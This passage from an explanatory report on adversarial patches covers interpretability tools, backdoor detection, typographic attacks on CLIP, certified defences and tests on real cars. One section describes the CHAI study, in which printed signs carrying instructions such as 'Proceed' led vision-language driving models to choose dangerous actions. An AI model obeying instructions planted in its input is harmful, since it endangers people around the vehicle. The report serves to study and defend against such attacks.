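Casper and colleagues then tested nine feature synthesis tools, which don't need a picture containing the trigger. These tools search for an image or patch that makes the network favour a chosen class. One was the patch method of Brown and colleagues, and others generated pictures that strongly activate particular neurons. The team surveyed ten groups of 100 people. Nine groups each saw the results of one tool, and the tenth saw the results of all nine. For each backdoor, participants had to choose the real trigger from eight options, so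 guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No tool helped people find the right trigger more than half the time overall, and none worked for the visual styles. Several of the better tools relied on an image generator, which tends to produce shapes that people can recognise. People scored best when they saw the results of all nine tools together, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

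The survey may underestimate how useful these tools are for finding patches. A search for something that makes the network answer "bullfrog" may find a patch that exploits an ordinary weakness and looks nothing like a smiley emoji. In the survey, this would count as a failure because people could not identify the emoji from it, even though the patch would be useful to someone checking whether patches can fool the network.

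### Predicting the network's answers

User studies give little support for the idea that people can learn enough from heatmaps to predict a network's errors, even when the heatmaps do not show a fault directly. The 2020 paper by Adebayo and colleagues describes an experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its answers to new images. The 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues cites a large study by Nguyen and colleagues in which heatmaps were no more effective than showing people similar images from the training data.

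*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports a study in which 173 people guessed how a text classifier would classify a review, then edited the review to make the model less confident. None of the explanations tested helped them guess the model's answers, but explanations of the model as a whole did help them reduce its confidence. For one of the two models studied, these explanations were the model's feature weights.

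Reducing a model's confidence by editing its input is close to what an attacker does. The result fits the evidence on patch placement, where a heatmap could help an attacker position the patch without showing whether the network would fail. However, the experiment used text, and the useful explanations described the whole model rather than its answer to a single input.

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a 2016 study whose design would suit patches well. Ribeiro and colleagues showed people explanations from two models with similar accuracy, only one of which had a bug, and asked which they preferred. For road signs, researchers could take two classifiers with the same accuracy on clean images, only one of which resists patches. They could then show engineers only the heatmaps of clean signs and ask them to choose the safer classifier.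 None of the studies described here tried this.

### How far these results apply to patches

Most of these experiments used faults that researchers had planted in the network, while the stop-sign stickers fooled a network that nobody had tampered with. Casper and colleagues point out that a backdoor usually creates a strong link between its trigger and the wrong answer, so it may be much easier to find than an ordinary fault. A tool that misses planted faults will probably miss ordinary ones too, but finding planted faults doesn't show that it can find ordinary ones. They also warn that 12 backdoors and a multiple-choice survey are too narrow a test to dismiss a tool.

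A backdoor has one trigger, or a family of similar ones, which a reviewer could in principle identify and remove. An ordinary network may respond to an enormous number of different patches. This makes it harder for a reviewer to list everything that could fool the network, but easier to find a single example, if one is enough.

Casper and colleagues also looked for weaknesses that a person could put into words in a ResNet-18 without backdoors. They optimised artificial patches, then searched 265,457 natural pictures for ones that produced similar activity in a late layer. They tested the 300 closest matches and kept the ten that worked best. They found, for example, that a picture of a cat pasted onto an envelope could make the network output "carton", and that pictures of red or orange cars could make it output "fiddler crab".

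For pairs of classes that the network already tended to confuse, 6.9% of the natural patches produced the chosen wrong answer on at least half of the images, as did 10.4% of the pieces cut from pictures of the target class. When the goal was to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the images, although optimised patches usually did. A list of the objects that confuse this network would therefore miss many of the errors that optimised patches can cause.

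An engineer today also knows more than the participants who had not heard about the cues, because adversarial patches have been public knowledge since 2017. The engineer can expect an ordinary classifier to be vulnerable, even without knowing which patch would fool it. If the network mislabeled a test image after the engineer added trial stickers to it, that would reveal the weakness without a heatmap.

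## Explaining the network's internal features, and the failures this has predicted

An investigator who kept Grad-CAM's activation maps separate, and knew what each one responds to, could work out what the network recognised the stickers as. They might also be able to predict which other objects would cause the error. Since 2019, several research teams have found failures by first describing a network's internal features, then picking an object or word that should favour a wrong class, and then adding it to pictures to see whether the network's answer changed.

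### How researchers describe a feature

Researchers usually call the filter behind each activation map a neuron. The simplest way to describe a neuron is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. If they all show water, "water" is a reasonable label.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated the labelling for a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. They used photographs in which people had marked the position of every object, part and colour, with 1,105 concepts in all. For each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, they took the 0.5% of positions where the neuron was most active and compared them with the positions of each concept:

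score = (positions in both areas) / (positions in either area)

Each label was scored by comparing the positions it covers with those where the neuron is active. The score is the number of positions they share divided by the number in either, so a perfect label would score 1. The best single labels averaged only 0.059. Descriptions of up to ten concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, raised the average to 0.099, which is still low. For one neuron, the best single label was "bullring", but the longer description showed that the neuron responded to most kinds of sports field.

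Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the neurons by hand and found that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and superposition is one explanation for them. They are a promising place to look for errors, because an object that activates one can raise the score of an unrelated class that also uses that neuron.

With a cutoff of 0.5%, a label of this kind describes only the positions where the neuron is most active and leaves out the other 99.5%, where it may be moderately active. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) make this criticism in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* and propose a separate description for each range of activation. The omission matters for patches if the interference account is right, because an attacker may then activate many features slightly and none strongly.

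Feature visualisation doesn't need labelled photographs. A program starts with an arbitrary image and uses gradients to change its pixels, much as an attacker does, but it tries to activate a feature and not to produce a class. It searches for the image that maximises

h · v

where h is the layer's feature vector at one position and v is the direction to be visualised. If v picks out a single neuron, the result is a picture of what activates that neuron most. Any other v gives a picture for a combination of neurons.

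A sparse autoencoder looks for better directions than the single neurons. It is a small second network that rewrites each feature vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ b + sum over j of f(j) × d(j)

Here b is a constant vector, d(j) is the jth direction on the list and f(j), which is never negative, is how active that feature is. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

|h − reconstruction|² + λ × sum of f(j)

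The list can have many more features than there are neurons, but the second term keeps most of the f(j) at zero for any one image. Researchers then label each feature by the images that activate it, as they would label a neuron. They hope that two concepts that share a neuron will become separate features. The formula doesn't guarantee that the network uses these features, so researchers have to check by changing a feature and seeing what happens to the answer.

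### Baseballs, igloos and sharks

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, used feature visualisation to map what a whole layer represents. They ran a million training photographs through InceptionV1, an older relative of the Inception-v3 network that the stop-sign team fooled, and kept the feature vector at one random position in each photograph. A program arranged these vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and made a picture of each average. They also estimated which classes each cell supports, using a calculation like Grad-CAM's but without averaging the gradients over positions.

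The team used the atlas to compare pairs of similar classes. One of the cells that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" had a picture that seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching on a baseball. This suggested that a baseball might count as evidence for a shark. When the team pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed the answer to "baseball".

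The atlas also suggested that the network recognised a scuba diver's air tank partly with features it used for steam locomotives, and that noodles in a picture made it more likely to choose "wok" over "frying pan". The team tested sets of ten such patches on 1,000 training photographs of the class in question. The patches made the network give the intended wrong answer on about 2 in 5 photographs, or about 1 in 2 when the team chose the best corner and size for each.

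These rates are for patches that people had selected. Carter and colleagues say that many comparisons between classes suggest no patch and that some pictures in the atlas have no effect, but they don't count these failures. The atlas's predictions as a whole must therefore be right less often than 2 in 5 suggests. They also acknowledge that optimised patches work far more reliably. But the baseball prediction meets the strict requirement for an explanation better than any heatmap described so far, because the researchers predicted what an untried patch would do, including which wrong class it would produce.

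Mu and Andreas made similar predictions from their written descriptions of neurons. Each neuron in the last layer of their network adds its activity, multiplied by a single weight, to the score for each class, so they could list the neurons that most favoured "clean room". One of these also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the network's answer to "clean room".

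The igloo did not have this effect on the other networks Mu and Andreas tried, so the weakness seems to be an accident of one network's training. Another error appeared in several networks. A neuron that made the label "swimming hole" more likely responded to water that was not blue, and when they coloured the water blue, several networks classified the image as "grotto". Mu and Andreas suggest that errors shared between networks come from biases in the training data. If so, training can leave the same network vulnerable to different patches for different reasons.

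The evidence consists of chosen examples, with no overall success rate. The igloo worked at most sizes and positions unless it was very small, while an example that made the network mistake a street for a fire escape was less reliable.

### Written words

The most effective patches found this way are words. CLIP, a family of models from OpenAI, learned from images and their captions. It turns an image and a piece of text into vectors of the same length and compares them:

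similarity = (image vector · text vector) / (length of image vector × length of text vector)

A user can make a classifier by writing a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the class whose text is most similar to the image.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports neurons in CLIP that respond to a photograph of something, a drawing of it and its written name. The neuron for Spider-Man, for example, also responds to the word "spider". According to OpenAI, another neuron responds both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. This suggested that writing dollar signs over a picture of a dog might make the network label it a piggy bank, and it did.

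To measure how often such attacks work, the team wrote each text in the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They classified the photographs with a linear classifier on top of CLIP's features.

| Text | Intended wrong class | How the team found it | Pixels changed | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trash | waste container | looking at neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | trying class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
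| meow | Siamese cat | looking at neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| dollar signs | piggy bank | looking at neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The neurons led to three of the reported attacks. The team found the other six, including "pizza", "rifle" and "iPod", by searching all the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked. Once they knew that CLIP responds to writing, they could find most of their attacks without looking inside it. The neurons were more useful for less obvious texts, since a search of class names would not have found "meow" or a row of dollar signs.

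Researchers knew that CLIP responds to writing before they devised the attacks. According to the credits of the paper by Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. He suggested written attacks after the team discovered that it used text to classify images. But a researcher could also have noticed this by testing CLIP on pictures of words, so the order of events doesn't show that studying the neurons was necessary.

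OpenAI reports that a handwritten label on a real object is often enough to fool the model, so these attacks need no computer. *SCAM*, a later benchmark of photographs with misleading labels, found that such labels significantly reduced the accuracy of many models that combine vision and language. Labels added digitally had much the same effect as real ones. Among the tested systems that pass an image network's output to a language model, those with larger language models were less susceptible.

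LISA-CNN is a different case, even though one set of stickers used to attack it spelled LOVE and HATE. Goh and colleagues point out that written attacks work only on models whose neurons respond to both words and things. LISA-CNN learned only from labelled road signs, without captions, so it could not have learned what the two words mean. Their shapes and positions are much more likely to have caused the error.

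### Automatic searches

People can study only a few pairs of classes in an atlas. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their tool, which found the cat on the envelope, looks for natural pictures that cause activity similar to that of optimised patches. It discards a picture if the target class is among the network's top ten predictions, because pasting in an obvious example of the target would reveal little.

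In this method the attack comes first and the description afterwards, the reverse of the order used with the atlas. The natural picture serves as a hypothesis about why the optimised patch works, for example that the network treats it like a cat, and pasting in the picture of the cat tests that hypothesis.

The team ran the search on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tended to confuse, and kept ten pictures for each pair. Counting only the best picture for each pair, about 19% worked at least half the time, compared with 6.9% of all the pictures. For all but one of the pairs, at least one picture worked on at least one photograph, but this is a lenient measure because each pair had ten pictures and 50 photographs to try them on. The program also found working patches for all nine earlier copy-and-paste attacks on ImageNet networks that the team knew of.

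Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, also turned descriptions of neurons into attacks, but without a person choosing the objects. They used a transformer version of CLIP, in which single neurons are hard to study. A neuron has almost no direct effect on the final image vector, and removing it changes little because other neurons compensate. The researchers therefore calculated each neuron's effect through the later attention layers, which they call its second-order effect.

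For any one neuron, this effect was significant on fewer than 2% of images, and it always pointed in roughly the same direction r. Since CLIP's image and text vectors can be compared, the team could approximate r as a sum of text vectors:

r ≈ sum over texts j of γ(j) × t(j)

where t(j) is the vector for text j and γ(j) is its weight. The texts with the largest weights describe the neuron. One neuron's list included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", which suggests that a scene with something yacht-like in it could also gain evidence for a car.

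To attack a pair of classes, the program takes v, the text vector of the wrong class minus that of the right one, and scores each of 30,000 common words:

score of word j = sum over neurons n of γ(j, n) × (v · r(n))

A word scores highly if it has a large weight in neurons that push the answer towards the wrong class. A language model then wrote descriptions of scenes containing the right class and some of the 25 highest-scoring words, and an image generator produced 100 pictures from these descriptions. The team removed pictures that showed the wrong class or left out the right one. The table gives the average number of pictures, out of 100, that CLIP misclassified when choosing between the two classes.

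| Right class → wrong class | Random neurons | Effect of removing neurons | Words closest to v | Second-order effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The success rates are low, but the comparison with random neurons shows that the descriptions contain real information about CLIP's errors. For birds and frogs, the lead over the closest words is too small to mean much, since the team ran each experiment only three times and the results varied widely. The images were also whole generated scenes, not patches stuck onto existing photographs. One of the team's additional examples involves confusion between stop signs and yield signs.

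Gandelsman and colleagues suggest using attacks like these to measure how good an explanation is, because better understanding of the network should lead to more successful attacks. Their method suits this purpose because it doesn't optimise the pictures against the network's answer. If it did, nobody could tell how much of the success came from the explanation.

### Repairs

An explanation that correctly identifies the steps behind an error should make it possible to remove them. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) did this for errors caused by written words in CLIP. It focused on attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention calculation that run side by side in each layer. In CLIP, these heads pass information from the squares of the image to an extra "class token", which the network uses to produce its final vector.

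The team first trained simple classifiers to name either the object or the written word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually. Information about the word was scarce in the early layers and then rose sharply in the second half of the network. To find the heads responsible, the team wrote text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there:

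score of a head = sum over images of (attention to the squares with text / attention to all squares)

A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored much higher than the rest. The program switched heads off one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, by setting their contribution to the class token to zero. It kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text. It stopped once accuracy on ordinary pictures would have fallen by a percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had not helped.

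The program never switched off more than 10.1% of the heads. On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes and misleading text, accuracy rose by up to 22.06 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one point. On other collections with misleading text, accuracy rose by up to 31 points. The largest losses on ordinary pictures were 1.74 points on aircraft and 1.17 on food, both in the same model.

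Hufe and colleagues also adjusted the heads without switching them off. Making these heads attend more to the class token and less to the image reduced the written word's influence on the answer, and doing the reverse increased it. Like the experiment that restored a single key in DETR, this one provides direct evidence about which internal steps change the output.

Models repaired with Dyslexify are worse at reading. This may be acceptable in a model that diagnoses skin lesions, one of the uses the team tested. It would probably be a poor trade-off for road signs, where a network may have to read the number to tell a limit of 45 from one of 35. The team's tests also used written words, and an optimised patch might affect the answer through different heads.

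Sparse autoencoders allow a narrower repair. If feature j responds to writing, a program can subtract that feature alone from the layer's activity:

new h = h − f(j) × d(j)

The network then continues from the new h. Everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in h, so images that don't activate the feature pass through unchanged. If the program instead replaced h with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the reconstruction error would affect every clean image and could lower ordinary accuracy. Hufe and colleagues list a 2025 defence by Joseph and colleagues that uses sparse autoencoders against written attacks.

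Others propose repairing a network by retraining it. Casper and colleagues suggest using their pasted pictures, and Gandelsman and colleagues suggest using their generated ones. Both teams leave this for future work, so it is unclear how much robustness it would add or whether the network would become vulnerable to other objects instead.

### Doubts about the descriptions

Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that feature visualisations can be misleading, because they are artificial images and a neuron may respond to these differently from photographs. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs in every photograph, but someone adds a term to its activation that is zero for all photographs and very large for a certain pattern of stripes. The optimiser that produces the visualisation will find the stripes, and the image will look nothing like a dog. Feature visualisations and gradients can both mislead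 because a network's behaviour on ordinary photographs does not determine its behaviour on images unlike them.

The copy-and-paste experiments partly address this criticism, because their results don't depend on how the visualisation looked. A baseball is a real object, and pasting one into a photo of a whale either makes the network classify the whale as a shark or doesn't. If a visualisation were misleading, the patches it suggested would fail. But this check only catches features that the visualisation wrongly suggested, because a reviewer would never test a feature that it had hidden.

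Zimmermann and colleagues reported in 2023 that individual units were no easier to interpret in larger vision models than in smaller ones. Goh and colleagues struggled to make feature visualisation work on the largest CLIP models but did better on the smaller ones. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, and could not interpret the other 6%. These are the researchers' own judgements, and a label can seem to fit a neuron well without predicting any errors.

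Single neurons may be the wrong unit to study. CLIP can often recognise a photograph of San Francisco, yet OpenAI's team found no neuron for the city. They suspect that the information lies in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form. Sparse autoencoders and the text descriptions by Gandelsman and colleagues are both attempts to describe such directions.

Researchers normally train sparse autoencoders on the activity that ordinary images cause, so the autoencoders may be bad at describing the activity that a patch causes. Yu and colleagues found that a patch can change the feature vectors under it by several times their usual length. An attacker might also be able to change the list of active features without changing the network's answer, as attackers have done with heatmaps. A researcher can test the autoencoder's description by subtracting the features that supposedly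 caused the error. If the original answer doesn't come back, the description has missed something.

Mu and Andreas also warn that their method's description of a neuron does not prove that the neuron causes a behaviour. They add that a network may represent a concept even if no description mentions it, since nobody may have labelled that concept in the photographs.

### Stickers that resemble nothing

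An optimised sticker need not resemble anything, unlike a baseball, an igloo or the word "trash", which are easy to name, and these methods are poorly suited to predicting one. The atlas shows only activity that occurred in its sample of ordinary photographs. Carter and colleagues add that it doesn't help people think about new combinations of features, which an optimiser is free to create.

In the clothing and traffic test by Casper and colleagues, optimised patches usually worked and natural pictures almost never did. This suggests that the natural pictures lacked most of what made the optimised patches work between these unrelated classes. The team also warns that a patch may look like something familiar but work through a pattern that people don't notice. The toaster patch is a possible example, since it worked much better than pictures of real toasters.

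So far, the more successful repair for optimised patches has been Yu and colleagues' limit on the length of feature vectors, which works without naming any features. Researchers have begun to study patches at the level of features in models that control robots. For an ordinary classifier, they still lack an account that traces an optimised patch through named features to the wrong class and then correctly predicts what a different patch will do.

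The stop-sign network would be a good place to try. LISA-CNN's last step is a weighted sum, so anyone with the weights can divide the effect of the stickers exactly among the values that enter it:

change in lead = sum over k of (value of k with stickers − value of k on the clean sign) × (w45(k) − wStop(k))

Here the lead is the Speed Limit 45 logit minus the Stop logit, and w45(k) and wStop(k) are the weights that connect value k to the two classes. If a few values account for most of the change, researchers could find out what those values respond to, restore them to their clean levels and see whether the answer returns to Stop. They could then use the descriptions to predict which stickers can fall off without the attack failing. If the change is spread over hundreds of values, as it was over the pixels of the invented patch, it may have no short description in terms of that layer's values.

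## Finding patch failures by testing, and what happens in real vehicles

Engineers can find out whether a patch fools a road-sign classifier even if they cannot explain what the patch does inside it. Before releasing the classifier, they optimise patches as an attacker would, test them on photographs they did not use for the optimisation, then print the best ones and photograph them on a real sign.

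Finding a patch that works shows that the weakness exists, and anyone can repeat the test, but failing to find one shows much less. If the most damaging patches an engineer finds leave the classifier right on 86% of the test images, a better attacker might still do more damage, so 86% is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the best possible attack. A lower limit requires a proof that covers every possible patch. Certified defences provide such proofs for patches up to a stated size.

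### How PatchCleanser gets its guarantee

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a certified defence that works with any image classifier. The defence covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, and compares the classifier's answers. A newer defence, *CertMask* (2025), still uses PatchCleanser as its state-of-the-art baseline.

Every possible patch must lie completely under at least one mask. If each mask is m pixels wide and starts s pixels after the previous one, the masks cover every patch up to this width:

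p = m − s + 1

On a 32-by-32 image, if masks 9 pixels wide start every 5 pixels, any patch 5 pixels wide fits completely under at least one mask. Counting from 0, a patch on pixels 4 to 8 just fits under the first mask, and a patch that starts at pixel 5 fits under the second. Six positions across and six down give 36 masks.

PatchCleanser then works in four steps:

1. The classifier labels 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label.
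2. If they disagree, the program finds the most common label. It then takes each mask that gave a different label, leaves it in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask.
3. If the label stays the same under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns it. Otherwise it discards that label and moves on to the next mask.
4. If no label passes this test, PatchCleanser returns the most common label from the first step.

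Suppose the classifier labels a clean stop sign correctly under every pair of masks, and an attacker adds a patch that changes the label to Speed Limit 45. PatchCleanser still returns Stop. In the first step, the labels can't all be Speed Limit 45, because one mask hides the whole patch and leaves the same image as a masked clean sign.

In the third step, the network may read the sign as Speed Limit 45 when the first mask leaves the patch visible. PatchCleanser discards that label because one of the second masks hides the patch and changes the label to Stop. The fourth step could return Speed Limit 45 only if Stop had been the less common label and had failed the second round. Stop can't have failed, because once the first mask hides the patch, the network reads the sign as Stop whichever second mask PatchCleanser adds.

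This proof doesn't use the patch's pattern or the network's layers, so the guarantee doesn't depend on knowing how patches work. To certify an image, a tester checks every pair of the 36 masks, which makes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues' defense reached 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image, and it classified 83.9% of clean images correctly.

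This check is suited to the laboratory because the tester needs the correct label and a clean image. A car's camera frame has no label and may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) describes a defence that can certify some patched images, which PatchCleanser cannot do. An older defence based on voting can also certify some patched images, but it was about 10% less accurate on clean images.

### Certified accuracy on road signs

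PatchCleanser at first certified almost none of the road-sign images it was tested on. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 2,000 test images from the German collection on which the stop-sign team had trained its second network. The guarantee was for one square patch covering 2.4% of the image.

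| Network | Training | Clean images, no defence | Clean images, PatchCleanser | Certified | Attacked images, PatchCleanser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-layer CNN | ordinary | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Five-layer CNN | with masks | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | with masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

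Many road signs differ only in a small symbol at the centre, which a single mask can hide. With ordinary training, the smaller network misclassified about 3% of images when the mask was at the edge, but 50% to 59% when it was over the centre. None of the 651 speed-limit signs passed the check, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same with the digits covered. The team then trained the networks on images that each had two random masks, with extra masks near the centre.

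The last row of the table gives the lower and upper limits on worst-case accuracy. No patch within the stated size can reduce the accuracy of ResNet-50 with PatchCleanser below 60.0% on these images, and the team's attack reduced it to 85.7%. For the 25.7% of images between the two limits, it is unknown whether a successful patch exists. The upper limit is probably too high, because the team optimised each patch at one random position and against the network without PatchCleanser.

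PatchCleanser's guarantee comes with more errors on clean signs. An undefended ResNet-50 misread 0.8% of them, while the defended version misread 6.3%. Since nearly every sign on the road is clean, a manufacturer might reasonably decide not to use the defence. PatchCleanser also needs at least 36 predictions per image, and up to 666 when their labels disagree.

A certificate shows that the answer is stable but not that the network bases it on good evidence. If two masks hide most of the digits on a speed-limit sign, a network that still gives the right number may be using the few visible strokes or an incidental detail in the background. Saxena and colleagues say that their training makes the network rely on cues away from the centre, but they don't identify those cues or report how many speed-limit signs passed after it.

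The team tested only digital patches and trained each network once. The certificates cover only a single square, while the 2018 art stickers were several pieces. Xiang and colleagues show that PatchCleanser can be adapted to other shapes and multiple patches, but someone has to choose the shapes, number and size in advance.

### Published attacks on production cars

A weakness in a classifier may not carry over to a whole car. Wang and colleagues tested this on four 2023 and 2024 car models, all from top-selling US brands. They published a list of five models that includes the four, but did not say which car gave which result.

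The team worked on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, driving at 5 mph towards stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they optimised stickers against two public detectors and then tried them on the cars. They used three published methods, including one by Eykholt and colleagues, to make six altered versions of each sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five recognition functions to test. The team tested each function with all six versions, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times.

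These attacks were meant to hide a sign, so the team counted a run as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The attack succeeded every time in two of the 30 combinations and failed every time in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks on networks other than the ones they were optimised against.

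Both successful attacks were on the stop-sign function of the same car, and the published success rates would not have predicted them. One used the method by Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred to other networks only 18.9% of the time in the original paper. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its developers had reported fooling a commercial vehicle.

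Each combination was tested only three times. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight, though this could hardly explain 28 such results. The larger uncertainty is what a more determined attacker could do. Wang and colleagues tested six fixed designs per sign, but someone who owned one of these cars could try hundreds of stickers on it and keep the best. The failed attacks show that the published designs transfer badly to these cars, which might still be fooled by a design made for them.

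The team estimates that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This seems too high, because the estimate counts all sales of five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four brands.

### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the low success rate is that cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Those cars dropped the sign from memory only after passing its position, whereas ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

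To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers must work at every moment when the car could detect it. If the approach has m such moments and the attack works at moment i with probability x(i), then

chance of hiding the sign = x(1) × x(2) × … × x(m)

An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs only one success:

chance of a false sign = 1 − (1 − x(1)) × (1 − x(2)) × … × (1 − x(m))

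If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments, the attacker hides a real sign about 3% of the time, because the attack must work at all five, and makes a false sign appear about 97% of the time, because it only has to work once.

An average over all video frames can therefore be very misleading. In the team's tests, the method by Eykholt and colleagues, given full access to a detector, hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10.0% at distances of 5 to 10 metres. Allowing for memory reduced the method's estimated success to 6.6%. That figure was calculated rather than measured on a car, and the calculation treats the moments as independent. If stickers that work at one moment are more likely to work at the next, the true figure would be higher.

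Memory can't be the whole explanation either. All six attacks failed on the car that recognised only stop signs, even though it did not keep them in memory, while the car that was fooled did keep its stop signs in memory. The detectors in these cars may differ from the two public ones in ways that affect whether the stickers work, but the team could not inspect them.

The experiment did not cover misreadings, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit. Wang and colleagues point out that the effect of memory on a misreading would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. The graffiti stickers of 2018, for example, fooled LISA-CNN at every position beyond 10 feet but failed at most of the nearer ones. A car that kept its first reading could still be showing a speed limit as it passed the sign, while a car that updated its reading would have a chance to correct the error.

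Both cars could contain the same classifier, so even a perfect explanation of it wouldn't be enough to predict which car misses the stop sign. An engineer also has to know how each car combines readings over time, which neither a heatmap nor a description of the classifier's internal features shows.

### Driving models that follow written signs

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and written questions as input and replies in words. In DriveLM, a research system of this kind, the model receives pictures from six cameras, answers questions about what is in the scene and what may happen next, and then gives an action such as braking. Because the model can read, an attacker can write an instruction on a sign.

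In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for signs that would make such a system choose a dangerous action. They used only the system's answers, not its gradients. A language model suggested short phrases, then used the results of testing them to suggest more. An optimiser then tried combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour to find one sign that would work on many images.

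For DriveLM, the team added the signs digitally to real driving photographs. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.8% of tests. On photographs that the search had not used, the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, the rate was 51.3%, but it was already 33.1% without a sign. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

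The team tested printed signs on a small robot car in a hallway, with a second robot car blocking its path. GPT-4o gave the command to drive on in 87.8% of tests when the sign was on the blocking car and 92.5% when the sign stood to one side. Without a sign, it gave that command in 4.3% of tests.

The wording mattered most, but colour could decide whether a sign worked. In one scene with pedestrians on a crossing, the word "Proceed" in black on neon green had no effect. According to *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026), the same word in yellow on a darker green made DriveLM drive on. In a separate comparison, signs telling GPT-4o to proceed worked 66.2% of the time in plain colours and 84.2% after the full search. That gap may overstate the effect of colour, because the plain signs used every phrase on the list while the search could choose the best phrase.

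UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) acknowledges that it is not yet entirely clear why a sign's appearance matters so much. Saying that the model follows signs correctly describes the weakness, but it would not have helped anyone predict that yellow letters would work where black ones failed.

These models also give reasons for their actions in plain language, but those reasons don't always reveal the attack, so heatmaps are still useful. In the hallway, GPT-4o's answer included a warning that the robot could hit something if it moved forward, then cited the sign as a reason to think moving was safe. A reader could at least identify the cause from that explanation. In another test, the attacker's sign changed DriveLM's action from braking to turning left across a crossing with people on it. Its stated reason was the traffic signal and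 road markings. The model may have treated the attacker's sign as a traffic signal, but an investigator who read only this answer would not learn that someone had added a sign.

Removing all text from the images would stop the attack, but a car has to read real signs, including those held up by road workers. Burbano and colleagues suggest adapting the certified defences developed for patches. Adapting the ones that use masks would be difficult, because PatchCleanser requires the answer to stay the same when any small region is hidden. In a wide view of a street, that region may contain a real stop sign, and hiding the sign should change what the car does.

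The CHAI experiments did not include a production car. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems, told Ismail that such an attack would matter only if a car relied on one of these models alone, and that its own system combines several models with separate safety checks. An unnamed source at a self-driving company said no production car was yet controlled by such a model alone. Other sensors may well prevent a collision that the model's command would cause, but the two companies' statements are industry assurances rather than test results.

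### Rules and standards

European law requires robustness more directly than it requires explanations of particular errors. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to manipulate them. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make a model err. Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output, but neither article prescribes heatmaps or any other method of explanation. These articles do not apply directly to cars covered by EU type-approval law, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes future rules for AI safety components in vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from December 2024 for AI in road vehicles, calls for manufacturers to support a safety argument with evidence. It treats both robustness and explainability as relevant properties,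 but it does not set a minimum level of resistance to patches.
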